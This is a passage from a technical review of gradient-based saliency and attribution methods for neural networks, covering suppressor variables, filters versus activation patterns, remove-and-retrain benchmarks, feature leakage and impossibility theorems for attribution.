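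This weakens the case for rejecting guided backpropagation based on the original test, but it doesn't contradict the finding that the method partly reconstructs the picture. A map could reproduce edges in general and still be stronger where a trained network is more active. The two-object tasks also have an advantage over ordinary photographs because the experimenters know which object the label depends on.

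*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how one draws the random weights. In its experiments, every method that leaves the gradients unmodified during the backward pass was sensitive to randomisation. For Integrated Gradients on an Inception network, the rank correlation dropped almost to zero once the last layer was randomised. The paper also suggests that randomisation makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

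Passing the tests is therefore only weak evidence that a map is accurate. If a map turns into noise when the weights are random, the correlation falls whether or not the original map was accurate. A program that ignored the network and drew a new random map each time would pass both of Adebayo and colleagues' tests. They presented the tests as a way to reject unsuitable methods, which the tests do reasonably well. Showing that the brightest pixels matter requires other evidence, such as removing those pixels and retraining the network.

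### Corrected and uncorrected gradients on brain data

A study's conclusion can depend on which correction the researchers choose. In *Brain-Behavior Modeling from Multimodal MRI using Opportunistic Pretraining and Common-Cohort Adaptation*, Rahman, Shuva and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict cognitive test scores, which are numbers rather than classes, from brain scans of children aged about ten. For participants held out of training, they computed signed gradients, gradient times input, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline and 50 steps.

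In the models selected for analysis, the importance scores from gradient times input and Integrated Gradients correlated at 0.96 or more. The raw gradient's scores disagreed with both. For crystallised cognition, which reflects accumulated knowledge, their correlation with the Integrated Gradients scores was −0.35, so inputs that ranked high by one method tended to rank low by the other.

The close agreement between the two corrected methods is weaker support for them than it seems. With a baseline of zero, both multiply the input by a gradient, and they differ only in whether they take that gradient at the input or average it along the line from zero to the input. For a linear model they are identical. Rahman and colleagues themselves said that agreement between two related methods does not validate either one. Less closely related methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison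 of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

The averaging may explain some of the disagreement with the raw gradient. Rahman and colleagues averaged the signed attributions over participants before taking absolute values, and noted that this lets values cancel. They also standardised the continuous inputs, so zero was roughly the average participant's value. In a linear network with weight w_j on input j, the average gradient would be w_j, but the average of gradient times input would be w_j times the input's mean, which is close to zero. An input with a strong and steady effect on the prediction could then rank near the top by the raw gradient and near the bottom by both corrected methods.

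## The view that a gradient is a filter and not the pattern it detects

Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad and the modified backward passes address problems that a linear model does not have. The gradient of a linear score is its weight vector, which is exact, free of noise and never saturated. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, argued that brain researchers often misread even this gradient. The weights show how a model extracts a signal from its inputs, but researchers took them to show where in the brain the signal was.

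### A sensor that records only noise

Suppose two sensors record brain activity, and a classifier has to tell which of two conditions a person is in. The signal s is +1 in one condition and −1 in the other. The first sensor picks up the signal together with a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat. The second picks up only the disturbance:

x1 = s + d, x2 = d.

Let d be normally distributed and independent of s, with both having variance 1. A classifier that uses only the sign of x1 is right about 84% of the time, and one that uses only x2 is right half the time, which is chance. But x1 − x2 equals s, so a classifier with weights (1, −1) never makes a mistake.

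The gradient of the classifier's score is (1, −1) at every input. A saliency map, which ignores the sign, would show the two sensors as equally important, although x2 alone carries no information about the condition. Statisticians call an input like x2 a suppressor variable. It is unrelated to the target but improves the prediction by helping remove noise from another input.

A suppressor can get the largest weight. If the disturbance reached the second sensor at half strength, the best weights would be (1, −2). Haufe and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping classes, in which the second channel gets twice the weight of the first, although its correlation with the class is 0.04 and the first channel's is 0.83.

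The corrections to the gradient do not help here. SmoothGrad averages identical gradients, so it returns (1, −1). At s = 1 and d = 2, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero attributes 3 to x1 and −2 to x2. These sum to the correct score of 1, but x2 still gets a large attribution.

### From filter to pattern

Haufe and colleagues call the weight vector w an extraction filter, because it computes an estimate of the signal, ŝ = w·x, from the data. To find where the signal appears, they use a model that runs in the opposite direction:

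x = a·ŝ + ε.

Here ε is the part of the data that is uncorrelated with ŝ, and a is the activation pattern. Each entry of a gives the strength and sign with which the signal appears in one input. Taking the covariance of both sides with ŝ removes ε and leaves

a = Cov(x, ŝ) / Var(ŝ).

In the example ŝ equals s, which has a covariance of 1 with x1 and 0 with x2. The pattern is therefore (1, 0).

For several signals, the filters form the columns of a matrix W, and the estimates are ŝ = Wᵀx. If Σ_x is the covariance matrix of the inputs and Σ_ŝ that of the estimated signals, the patterns are the columns of

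A = Σ_x W Σ_ŝ⁻¹.

Haufe and colleagues proved that no other choice of A leaves noise uncorrelated with the estimated signals, provided that none of these signals is a combination of the others.

A filter can also give zero weight to a sensor where the signal is present. The filter that recovers the disturbance d is (0, 1), since x2 equals d, but the pattern is (1, 1), since d appears in both sensors. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who used classifier weights to decide where to cut could make both kinds of mistake.

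For a single signal, the filter and the pattern point in the same direction when Σ_x w is a multiple of w. This happens if the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances. If the inputs are uncorrelated but have different variances, each entry of the pattern is the weight times that input's variance, up to a common factor. The filter and the pattern then have the same signs and the same zeros, but may rank the inputs differently. Neighbouring voxels and pixels are usually correlated, so neither case is likely to apply to brain scans or photographs.

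Forcing most of the weights to zero does not reliably fix the problem, because the classifier's accuracy may depend on the suppressor. In the example, removing x2 lowers the accuracy from 100% to 84%.

Haufe and colleagues tested the formula on simulated data with 64 channels in an 8 by 8 grid. The signal appeared in the upper left and lower left corners, and a stronger disturbance appeared in the upper left and upper right corners. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples, trained logistic regression models on them, and correlated each map with the true signal pattern.

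| Map | Correlation with the true pattern |
| --- | --- |
| Weights, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Weights, penalty that favours zeros | 0.65 |
| Weights, penalty on squared size | 0.76 |
| Patterns computed from the weights | 0.96 to 0.99 |
| Covariance of each channel with the class | 0.96 to 0.99 |

The last row can be computed without a classifier. Haufe and colleagues point out that, for a least-squares classifier, the pattern is exactly proportional to the covariance of each input with the class. In that case, the pattern describes the data and gives no information about how the model works.

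They also had evidence from a real recording of electrical activity on a resting person's scalp. They extracted five components with a strong alpha rhythm and checked whether a single electrical source in the brain could explain each component's pattern and filter. The best-fitting sources had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98 with the patterns, but just 0.27 to 0.56 with the filters. Only the patterns are therefore physically plausible as maps of where the activity came from.

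### Patterns in a deep network

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in *Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017). They argued that an explanation method should at least work for a linear model, the simplest neural network. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation both return the weight vector of a linear model, so they also give (1, −1) in the two-sensor example.

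However, filters and patterns do not have to differ. If the noise is equally strong in every direction, no choice of weights can cancel it, and the smallest weight vector that recovers the signal points along the pattern. Kindermans and colleagues therefore had to measure whether the weights in a trained network resemble patterns.

They treated each unit as a linear model with output y = w·x, where x is the input from the layer below. The "signal" is the part of x that varies with y, and its pattern is a = Cov(x, y)/Var(y).

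A ReLU complicates this because it turns every negative y into zero, so the weights only need to cancel noise when y is positive. They therefore estimated one pattern for positive y and another for negative y. The positive one is

a₊ = (E₊[x·y] − E₊[x]·E[y]) / (w·E₊[x·y] − w·E₊[x]·E[y]),

where E₊ is the average over inputs with positive y, and E the average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that w·a₊ = 1.

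They proposed two methods based on these patterns. PatternNet runs the usual backward pass but replaces each unit's weights with a₊, to show the signal that the network detected. PatternAttribution instead multiplies each weight by the matching entry of a₊, to show how much each part of the signal contributed to the output. In the two-sensor example, both methods give (1, 0).

Their main test used VGG-16, a 16-layer network trained on ImageNet. For each unit, they subtracted the estimated signal from the input and tried to predict the unit's output from the remainder with a linear model. If the estimate had captured the whole signal, this prediction would fail. They estimated the patterns on half of the training images, fitted the linear models on the other half and tested them on 50,000 validation images.

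The weight vectors captured some of the signal in the first layer, but in higher layers they captured little more than random directions did. The estimated patterns captured much more in every layer. This comparison is biased towards the patterns, because Kindermans and colleagues derived them by optimising the same measure. The weights' poor result against random directions is more informative, because the random directions were not optimised for that measure.

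In a second test, they replaced the highest-ranked patches of a photograph, one by one, with each patch's average colour and measured how quickly the network's confidence in its original answer fell. PatternAttribution with separate positive and negative patterns caused by far the fastest drop. But the simpler version, with one pattern per unit, did worse than the weights, even though it had captured the signal of individual units much better.

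A more accurate pattern for each unit therefore does not guarantee a better map for the whole network. The covering test is also open to Sundararajan and colleagues' objection that the network was never trained on partly covered pictures.

### Benchmarks with a known answer

No one knows which variables in ordinary photographs are suppressors, so Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, returned to the 8 by 8 grid and treated each channel as a pixel. They counted a pixel as important only if it was statistically related to the class. They generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images at each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers, which reached almost perfect accuracy at the highest strength.

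Each map's score was the area under the ROC curve for ranking class-related pixels above unrelated ones, where 0.5 is chance. At the highest signal strength, activation patterns, PatternNet and PatternAttribution came close to 1, while LIME and two methods based on shuffling one pixel's values levelled off at about 0.6.

The gradient marked the upper right corner, which contained the disturbance but no signal. It was still far from the worst method, ranking just behind PatternNet and PatternAttribution among the neural-network methods that explain one image at a time. The shuffling methods gave the corner with only the disturbance a higher score than the corner with only the signal, probably because shuffling a suppressor stops the classifier from cancelling the noise.

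The patterns' success is not very surprising, because in these linear data a pixel is related to the class exactly when its covariance with the class is nonzero, and the pattern measures almost the same thing. The more useful result is how much importance the other methods gave to pixels unrelated to the class.

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, derived exact results for two inputs, where only x1 depends on the class but the noise in x1 and x2 is correlated. If the correlation is c and the noise has standard deviations σ1 and σ2, the best weights are in the ratio

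w1 : w2 = 1 : −c·σ1/σ2.

With variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the ratio of the informative input's weight to the suppressor's is 1 to −1.01, so the suppressor's weight is slightly larger in magnitude. Integrated Gradients, LIME and several other methods also give the suppressor a nonzero value.

The activation pattern and the feature importance ranking measure (FIRM) both assign the suppressor exactly zero. FIRM computes the model's average output for each value of one input and measures how much that average varies. Both methods use the correlations in the data as well as the model.

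*XAI-TRIS* (2023) extends the tests to nonlinear problems, using images of tetrominoes, the four-square shapes from Tetris, on backgrounds of white noise, correlated noise or ImageNet photographs. The position of the shape gives the correct answer, and the backgrounds can contain suppressors. In a real photograph, a patch of background that reflects the general lighting could act as a suppressor if a network uses it to correct the object's brightness.

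Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, proposed PatternLocal, a method that computes a local version of the pattern. It takes a linear approximation to the model near one input, for example from LIME or a gradient, and converts the approximation's weights into a pattern. They report that PatternLocal consistently outperformed other methods on the XAI-TRIS data and reduced false positives. They tuned the methods' settings extensively on that benchmark, which may be harder to do well for a real classifier whose correct map is unknown.

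It is still uncertain how much suppressors distort explanations in practice. Wilming and colleagues wrote in 2021 that the effect was hard to estimate and could differ considerably between fields.

### Right about the model

Someone who only wants to understand the model can reasonably consider the gradient correct, because the output does depend on x2. Raising x2 by 1 while x1 stays fixed lowers the score by 1. If the second sensor came loose and always read zero, the classifier's accuracy would fall from 100% to 84%. An engineer who maintains the device needs to know this and could not learn it from the activation pattern.

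Wilming and colleagues anticipate this reply in their 2021 benchmark paper. They accept that knowing a variable's influence on the output can help with debugging, but argue that one cannot understand a model without considering its training data. In the example, x1 − x2 is always +1 or −1, so a small change to x2 alone produces an input that never occurs in the data. When the disturbance rises, both sensor readings rise together and the score stays the same.

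This is a good reason not to treat the gradient as a description of the data, but the gradient can still describe the model accurately. A loose sensor causes a kind of change that the training data do not contain.

The pattern can be just as misleading about the model. Suppose a third sensor records x3 = s + e, where e is independent noise. The classifier already recovers s perfectly from the first two sensors, so the best weight for x3 is zero.

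| Sensor | Contents | Weight | Pattern | Weight × pattern |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| x1 | s + d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | d | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| x3 | s + e | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The pattern gives x3 as large a value as x1, although changing x3 has no effect on the score. More generally, two classifiers that give the same outputs on the data have the same pattern, even if they use different inputs. The Parzen-window imitation of Baehrens and colleagues has the same weakness. Wilming and colleagues suggested keeping only the inputs that both influence the model and relate to the target, which leaves x1 in this example. PatternAttribution's products also pick out x1.

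The gradient is wrong, then, only when people read it as showing where the class information is. Wilming and colleagues describe a case where this mistake could matter in practice. The normal level of a disease marker differs between men and women, but the disease is equally common in both, so a model can diagnose more accurately by correcting for sex. A doctor who sees that sex has a large weight might wrongly conclude that sex affects the risk of disease, or might know that it doesn't and distrust a good model.

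*Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) also argues that explanations showing which inputs would have to change to alter a prediction may include suppressors, and that changing a suppressor in the real world may have no effect on the target.

### Maps of the brain again

The brain researchers wanted to know where information was. In their 2012 paper on signed maps, Rasmussen and colleagues begin with an interest in "the brain pattern reflecting the underlying neural encoding" and then map the locations that matter to the classifier's decisions. These maps are averages of gradients, so they show filters rather than the patterns the researchers were interested in. Squaring the derivatives does not solve this problem, since the squared map in the two-sensor example is (1, 1).

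Reproducibility does not rule out a suppressor either. In the simulation by Haufe and colleagues, the false weights in the upper right corner were highly stable across repetitions and would have passed a test of statistical significance. A disturbance that affects the same place in every subject could produce an equally stable false spot on a brain map.

Agreement with known anatomy is better protection against suppressors. The maps for finger movement and visual stimulation highlighted the areas researchers expected, so suppressors are unlikely to explain their main findings. A brain map is useful for discovery when it shows a bright spot in an unexpected area, but such a spot would be much harder to trust.

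However, replacing the gradients with patterns would not always have worked. In the merged task of Rasmussen and colleagues, the classifier had to distinguish "left or right" scans from "neither or both" scans. If activity on each side of the visual cortex is either 0 or 1, and the conditions are equally common, each side is active in half of the scans in each class. Activity on each side then has zero covariance with the class, so the activation pattern and FIRM are both zero on both sides.

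The 2021 benchmark's definition of importance would also count both sides of the visual cortex as unimportant, although together they determine the class. Wilming and colleagues acknowledged that in nonlinear problems the information can lie in the relations between inputs. In this task, the squared gradient map can find both sides, while a map of each voxel's covariance with the class would miss them.

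## Whether large gradients mark the pixels a network uses

A linear classifier's gradient is nonzero for exactly the inputs that the classifier uses, even when some of them carry no information about the class. Researchers dispute whether gradients also identify the inputs that a deep network uses. In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) turned the assumption behind saliency maps into a testable claim that coordinates with larger gradients, in absolute value, are more relevant to the model's prediction. They used the gradient of the predicted class's score.

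The answer depends heavily on how one measures a pixel's relevance. An obvious way is to delete the pixels with the largest gradients and see how much worse the network performs.

### Deleting pixels from a fixed network

Sundararajan and colleagues distrusted deletion tests, since a network may fail on damaged pictures simply because it has never seen any like them. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect with ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network with skip connections. It classified 76.68% of the ImageNet test photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained from scratch on photographs damaged in the same way reached 63.53%.

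The remaining tenth of the pixels therefore still held most of the information. The original network's accuracy fell sharply mainly because the pictures had become unfamiliar, so a steep drop after deleting the highest-ranked pixels is weak evidence that the ranking is correct. Comparing it with the drop from random deletion helps only partly, because one large hole may disturb a network differently from thousands of scattered specks.

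### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR, short for "remove and retrain":

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the average colour.
3. Train five new networks from random weights on the altered training images, and average their accuracy on the altered test images.

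A good ranking should reduce accuracy more than a random one. They ran the test on ImageNet, on Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and on Food 101 (photographs of dishes). With 90% of the pixels removed, the accuracies were as follows:

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food 101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing removed | 76.68% | 66.65% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 38.12% | 68.37% |
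| Edge filter that ignores the network | 65.94% | 44.33% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 56.08% | 78.36% |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.20% | 60.30% | 80.87% |
| SmoothGrad with squared gradients | 11.09% | 12.40% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 9.23% | 15.69% |

Removing the pixels that the plain gradient ranked highest lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. This result, shown in the table, does not test the assumption about magnitude, because the ranking used signed values. Removing the top 90% by signed value leaves the pixels with the most negative derivatives, which are usually among the largest in magnitude. In a supplementary experiment, Hooker and colleagues squared the gradients before ranking them, which gives the same order as ignoring the sign. That ranking did slightly better than a random one.

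A new network could also learn to predict the class from the pattern of missing pixels, because the ranking used to remove them comes from a network that has already predicted a class, usually the right one on training images. The positions of randomly removed pixels contain no information about the class, which may be part of the reason why random removal reduced accuracy more.

VarGrad and SmoothGrad with squared gradients did far better than any other method. Squaring alone brought only small gains, and ordinary SmoothGrad, which averages without squaring, was no better than random, so the improvement came from squaring and averaging together. Hooker and colleagues could not explain this, but noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects, while the others removed scattered pixels. The test probably favours removing whole objects, because neighbouring pixels are similar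 and a retrained network can make up for scattered gaps much more easily than for a missing object.

### Comparing the highest-ranked pixels with the lowest

Shah and colleagues pointed out that the assumption compares large gradients with small ones, whereas ROAR looks only at what happens when the top of the ranking is removed. They kept the top k% of the pixels in each image, set the rest to zero and retrained. They then did the same with the bottom k%. Their measure, DiffROAR, is

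DiffROAR(k) = accuracy after retraining on the top k% − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k%.

A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means the pixels with small gradients were more useful to the new network than those with large ones. The results for ordinarily trained networks varied with the dataset and the network. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) was a fully connected network with two hidden layers.

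| Images | Network | DiffROAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | positive at every k below 100% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | MLP | about the same as a random ranking for most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | negative for k below about 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet-18 | negative for k below about 40% |

Adversarially trained networks had clearly positive scores on all four datasets.

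Replacing the deleted CIFAR-10 pixels with noise instead of zeros did not change the results, and neither did different training settings. The type of network mattered more. Among three other convolutional networks, the score with 20% of the pixels kept was about −5 percentage points for DenseNet-121, 2 for Inception v3 and 1 for VGG-11. For ordinary convolutional networks, the safer summary is that the score is near chance, so it would be wrong to conclude that large gradients generally mark the less informative pixels.

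Retraining also changed some conclusions. When Shah and colleagues tested the original networks on the masked images without retraining them, the ordinary MLPs appeared to satisfy the assumption, but the ordinary ResNets still violated it.

### Informative pixels and used pixels

Retraining avoids the problem of unfamiliar pictures, but it replaces the network one wanted to explain. *GANMEX* (2020), which proposes a way to choose baselines for attribution, notes that ROAR is more informative about whether a method finds the key features of a dataset than about one particular model. Shah and colleagues said the main limitation of both tests is that they assume the retrained networks learn the same features as the original. They cited evidence that networks with the same architecture tend to learn similar features.

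That evidence does not settle the matter, because a new network can only use what is left in the altered images. A version of the sensor example from the previous section shows how misleading this can be. Let

x1 = s + d, x2 = d/2, x3 = s + e,

where s is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and d and e are independent normal disturbances with variance 1. A classifier with weights (1, −2, 0) recovers s perfectly. Its gradient correctly separates the two sensors that the classifier uses from the one that it ignores. Setting x2 to zero lowers the classifier's accuracy to 84%, and setting x3 to zero changes nothing.

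A classifier retrained on only the top-ranked sensor, x2, has an accuracy of 50%, because x2 records only the disturbance. One retrained on only the bottom-ranked sensor, x3, has an accuracy of 84%. DiffROAR is therefore −34 percentage points, even though the gradient correctly showed which sensors the original classifier used.

The artificial data that Hooker and colleagues used to validate ROAR have the same property. They generated 16 inputs, only four of which depended on the class, and fitted a linear model. They deleted the 12 uninformative inputs first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they started deleting the informative inputs. They took this as evidence that retraining exposes a bad ranking.

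But all 16 inputs also contained a shared disturbance, roughly ten times as strong as the signal, and the best linear weights use the uninformative inputs to cancel it. The original model therefore did rely on those inputs, and its loss of accuracy reflected that reliance. Retraining correctly showed where the class information was, but was misleading about which inputs the original model used.

Redundant inputs can also hide a correct ranking. If two inputs are identical and a network uses only one, the gradient ranks that input first. A network retrained without it can switch to the other, so its accuracy does not fall. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this problem and suggested looking for a sudden drop in accuracy once all copies of the information are removed.

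So a negative DiffROAR score on CIFAR-10 does not prove that large gradients failed to mark the pixels the ResNet used. Nobody knows how much that network relied on redundant inputs or on inputs that cancel noise.

### A digit and an uninformative block

To avoid this uncertainty, Shah and colleagues built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which they knew where the class information was. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other always contains a square with two diagonals, which carries no information about the class. The order of the blocks is random.

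An MLP and a ResNet-18 were trained on images that each contained a digit and an uninformative block, and both reached a test accuracy of 99.99%. Blanking the uninformative block left the predicted class unchanged in almost every image. Yet the gradients of both networks highlighted that block as well as the digit. The gradients of adversarially trained networks highlighted only the digit.

Shah and colleagues then made BlockMNIST-Top, in which the digit is always in the top block. On these images, the gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted the digit and left the other block dark. Since the blocks had not changed, the gradients must have highlighted the uninformative block earlier because the digit appeared there in other images. They call this effect feature leakage, meaning that the gradient at one input highlights places where evidence appears in other inputs.

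The effect does not depend on the choice of digits, since it also appeared with 2 against 4, 3 against 7 and all ten digits. Random starting weights are an unlikely cause, because in four image datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

Five other methods also highlighted the uninformative block, which complicates the claim that the networks did not use it. One was occlusion, the kind of test that Zeiler and Fergus ran with a grey square. Occlusion does not rely on derivatives, so its maps suggest that covering part of the block does change the score. The blanking test checked only whether the predicted class changed, so the block may have affected the score without ever deciding the class.

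### The theorem on feature leakage

Shah and colleagues also proved that leakage can occur in a simplified version of this problem. The input consists of d blocks of numbers. The class y is +1 or −1, and one randomly chosen block in the first half contains the signal y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length 1. Every block also contains random noise of length at most η, where η < 1/(10d). The blocks in the second half contain only noise.

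The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, and the theorem applies in the limit of infinitely many units. The proof builds on Chizat and Bach's result that if gradient descent on both layers converges, it converges to a max-margin classifier. For weights of a fixed total size, such a classifier makes its smallest score in favour of the correct class on any training example as large as possible.

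The theorem states that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, at every data point, has the same nonzero length in every block of the first half and is zero in every block of the second half. (The theorem uses the gradient of the training loss, which for two classes is the gradient of the score multiplied by a number.) The gradient therefore shows which blocks can contain a signal, but not which block contains it at a given data point.

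The simplest case has ten coordinates and no noise. One of the first five coordinates is +1 or −1, and all the others are zero. Up to a constant factor, the classifier in the proof computes

f(x) = relu(1 + s) − relu(1 − s), with s = x1 + x2 + x3 + x4 + x5.

For s between −1 and 1 this equals 2s, so the network adds up the five coordinates. At the input (1, 0, 0, ..., 0) only x1 contains a signal, but the output has the same derivative with respect to each of x1 to x5. The data lie where one of the two units switches, but the five derivatives are equal on both sides of the switch. When Shah and colleagues trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on these data, its gradients also had equal weight on all five coordinates.

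The theorem shows that one max-margin classifier leaks, but not whether others exist or whether training would reach them instead. It also assumes that training converges, and it doesn't cover convolutional networks or networks with several hidden layers. The proof is still useful because it gives a simple explanation for leakage, which is that adding up the evidence from every possible place is a good way to classify these inputs.

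### Sensitive to a place, but not using it

The gradient of the summing network correctly measures sensitivity. At (1, 0, 0, ..., 0), lowering x2 from 0 to −0.1 lowers the score as much as lowering x1 by 0.1. But the gradient is a poor guide to which pixels the network uses, because the whole score at this input comes from x1.

The same distinction applies to BlockMNIST. A network that looks for a digit in both blocks can respond to a stroke added to either one, so its gradient can be large in the block that has no digit. Shah and colleagues accept that this is natural in hindsight. They object that people usually read a saliency map as showing which parts of a particular picture mattered, and would take marks on the block with no digit to mean that it was important. That conclusion can be false even when the gradient is accurate.

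For the summing network, multiplying the gradient by the input solves the problem, since x2 to x5 are zero and only x1 gets credit. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives the same answer. But on BlockMNIST, Integrated Gradients also highlighted the uninformative block. That block contains ink, so multiplying by the pixel values does not remove it.

Something similar can happen with medical images. In *Evaluating saliency methods on artificial data with different background types*, Budding, Eitel and colleagues (2021) added two small round lesions to half of their images. The backgrounds were either artificial noise or slices of real brain scans. Their convolutional networks detected the lesions with an average accuracy of 98% on noise and 94% on brain scans.

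The plain gradient located the lesions relatively well on both backgrounds, while guided backpropagation and the deconvnet mostly reproduced the background. But the gradient also marked lesions in images that had none, mainly in the brain scans. Leakage would explain this, because a lesion could appear in many places in the upper half of the image, and the network had to be sensitive to all of them.

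Budding and colleagues calculated their scores only on images that contained lesions, so the false lesions that the gradient marked in healthy images did not count against it. A doctor using the gradient to read a healthy patient's scan would see these errors.

### What counts as the correct map

Researchers who test with planted features still have to decide what the correct map is. *Local Label-Informed Feature Transfer for Generating Ground-Truth Medical Images* (2026) criticises benchmarks that paste artificial shapes onto healthy images, because the shapes look too little like real disease. That criticism also applies to round artificial lesions. Expert annotations are an imperfect alternative, because experts may miss lesions or mark healthy tissue. The paper proposes generating brain scans with more realistic lesions at controlled locations.

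Realistic lesions would improve the test images but would not show which part of a lesion a network uses. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) studies relatives of Grad-CAM. It avoids ordinary photographs because a network may rely on the background, as in the earlier example of boats recognised by the water. Instead, it places circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes that carry no information about the class, and assumes that the network's decision depends on the area of the shape.

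That is reasonable for rejecting a map that highlights the background, provided the network doesn't need the background to cancel noise. It is less convincing for grading maps within the shape. A network could tell a square from a circle by a single corner, so a map that marked only that corner would be right but score badly.

A benchmark can also accidentally favor an attribution method through its definition of the correct answer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tests attribution methods on artificial tables with 20 input columns and a known function that determines the class. For the nonlinear datasets, it defines the correct attribution as the input times the gradient of that function. If a network learned the function perfectly, gradient times input would therefore get a perfect score. Such a benchmark can measure how closely a method recovers those products, but not whether they are the right measure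 of importance.

### Finding a cue that nobody suspected

People often use saliency maps to check whether a network relies on a spurious cue, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this use in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted cues in the training data and confirmed that the networks relied on them. The explanations they tested, including attribution maps, were ineffective when the user did not know the cue in advance, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution maps could also make a network appear to rely on a cue when it did not.

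*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) addresses the same problem with a different measure and reaches a more favorable conclusion about some methods. The disagreement is partly about what counts as detection. The maps of a network that relies on the cue may differ systematically and measurably from those of a network that doesn't, even if a person looking at one map would not notice.

In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs, with a translucent watermark added to some of the pictures. In one training set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had the watermark. In another, half of each had it, and in a third, none did. The networks trained on the first set relied on the watermark. Their area under the ROC curve was 0.92 on test pictures with the same imbalance, but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common in both classes.

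The attribution maps hardly reflected this difference. In all three groups of networks, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, depending on the method. Whether training had linked the watermark to dogs or spread it equally explained only 2% to 3%. An edge filter that used no information from the networks also highlighted the watermark.

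The maps gave watermarks the most importance in networks trained on pictures without them. This was not entirely an error, because those networks' area under the curve fell from 0.90 to 0.87 when half of the test pictures had a watermark. A bright watermark in a map can therefore indicate that the network is sensitive to it, even if the network never learned to associate it with a class.

Clark and colleagues tested five methods, including Integrated Gradients and the deconvnet, but not the plain gradient. Some of the effect seems to come from multiplying by the pixel values, which the plain gradient does not involve. When they reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values, Gradient SHAP (a method related to Integrated Gradients) gave the bright watermark less importance than the same area without it. Integrated Gradients did the same for two of the three groups of networks.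 The plain gradient might therefore have done better or worse than the methods in the study.

### What the impossibility theorems cover

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that some attribution methods can be useless for predicting how a model responds to changes. Their main theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, averaged if the baseline consists of several inputs. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, which divides the output among features using the theory of cost sharing.

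The theorem does not cover the plain gradient, gradient times input, SmoothGrad or LIME, which are not complete in general.

A one-input example shows the idea. Take a baseline of 0, an input of 2 and the two models

f(x) = relu(x − 1),
g(x) = x up to 1.5, and 3 − x after that.

Both f and g equal 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. With one input, completeness forces the attribution to be 1 for both functions. But increasing x slightly from 2 raises f and lowers g. The user can see this from the gradient, which is 1 for f and −1 for g, but not from the attribution.

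The general theorem allows many inputs and any two ways a model might respond within a chosen distance of the input. It requires the baseline to extend beyond that distance, and the class of models to be rich enough, as ReLU networks are, to behave one way nearby and another way further off. If a user has only a complete and linear attribution, the probabilities of correctly recognising each response add up to at most 1 in the worst case, which is no better than tossing a coin.

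Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the plain gradient can perfectly distinguish a model that is sensitive to an input from one that is nearly insensitive to it, if the changes to the input are small enough. This result goes little beyond the definition of a derivative.

The worst case may never arise in a trained network, so they also tested experimentally whether attributions could predict which direction of change in an input raised the output, and which inputs affected it strongly. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range. On simple tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better than Integrated Gradients and SHAP. On images, all the methods, including the gradient, performed close to random guessing.

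The result for images is less favorable to the gradient than any of the theorems. This may partly reflect how little one pixel affects the output, since smaller changes sometimes produced no difference within the computer's precision. The result is weaker evidence about whether gradients can identify larger groups of pixels, such as a watermark.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model many times on inputs changed to test it. To find out whether a network relies on a watermark, for example, one can run it on the same pictures with and without the watermark. This measures reliance much more directly than a saliency map does, but someone has to suspect the watermark first, and Adebayo and colleagues were concerned with cases where nobody does.

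## Why robust networks have gradients that look like objects

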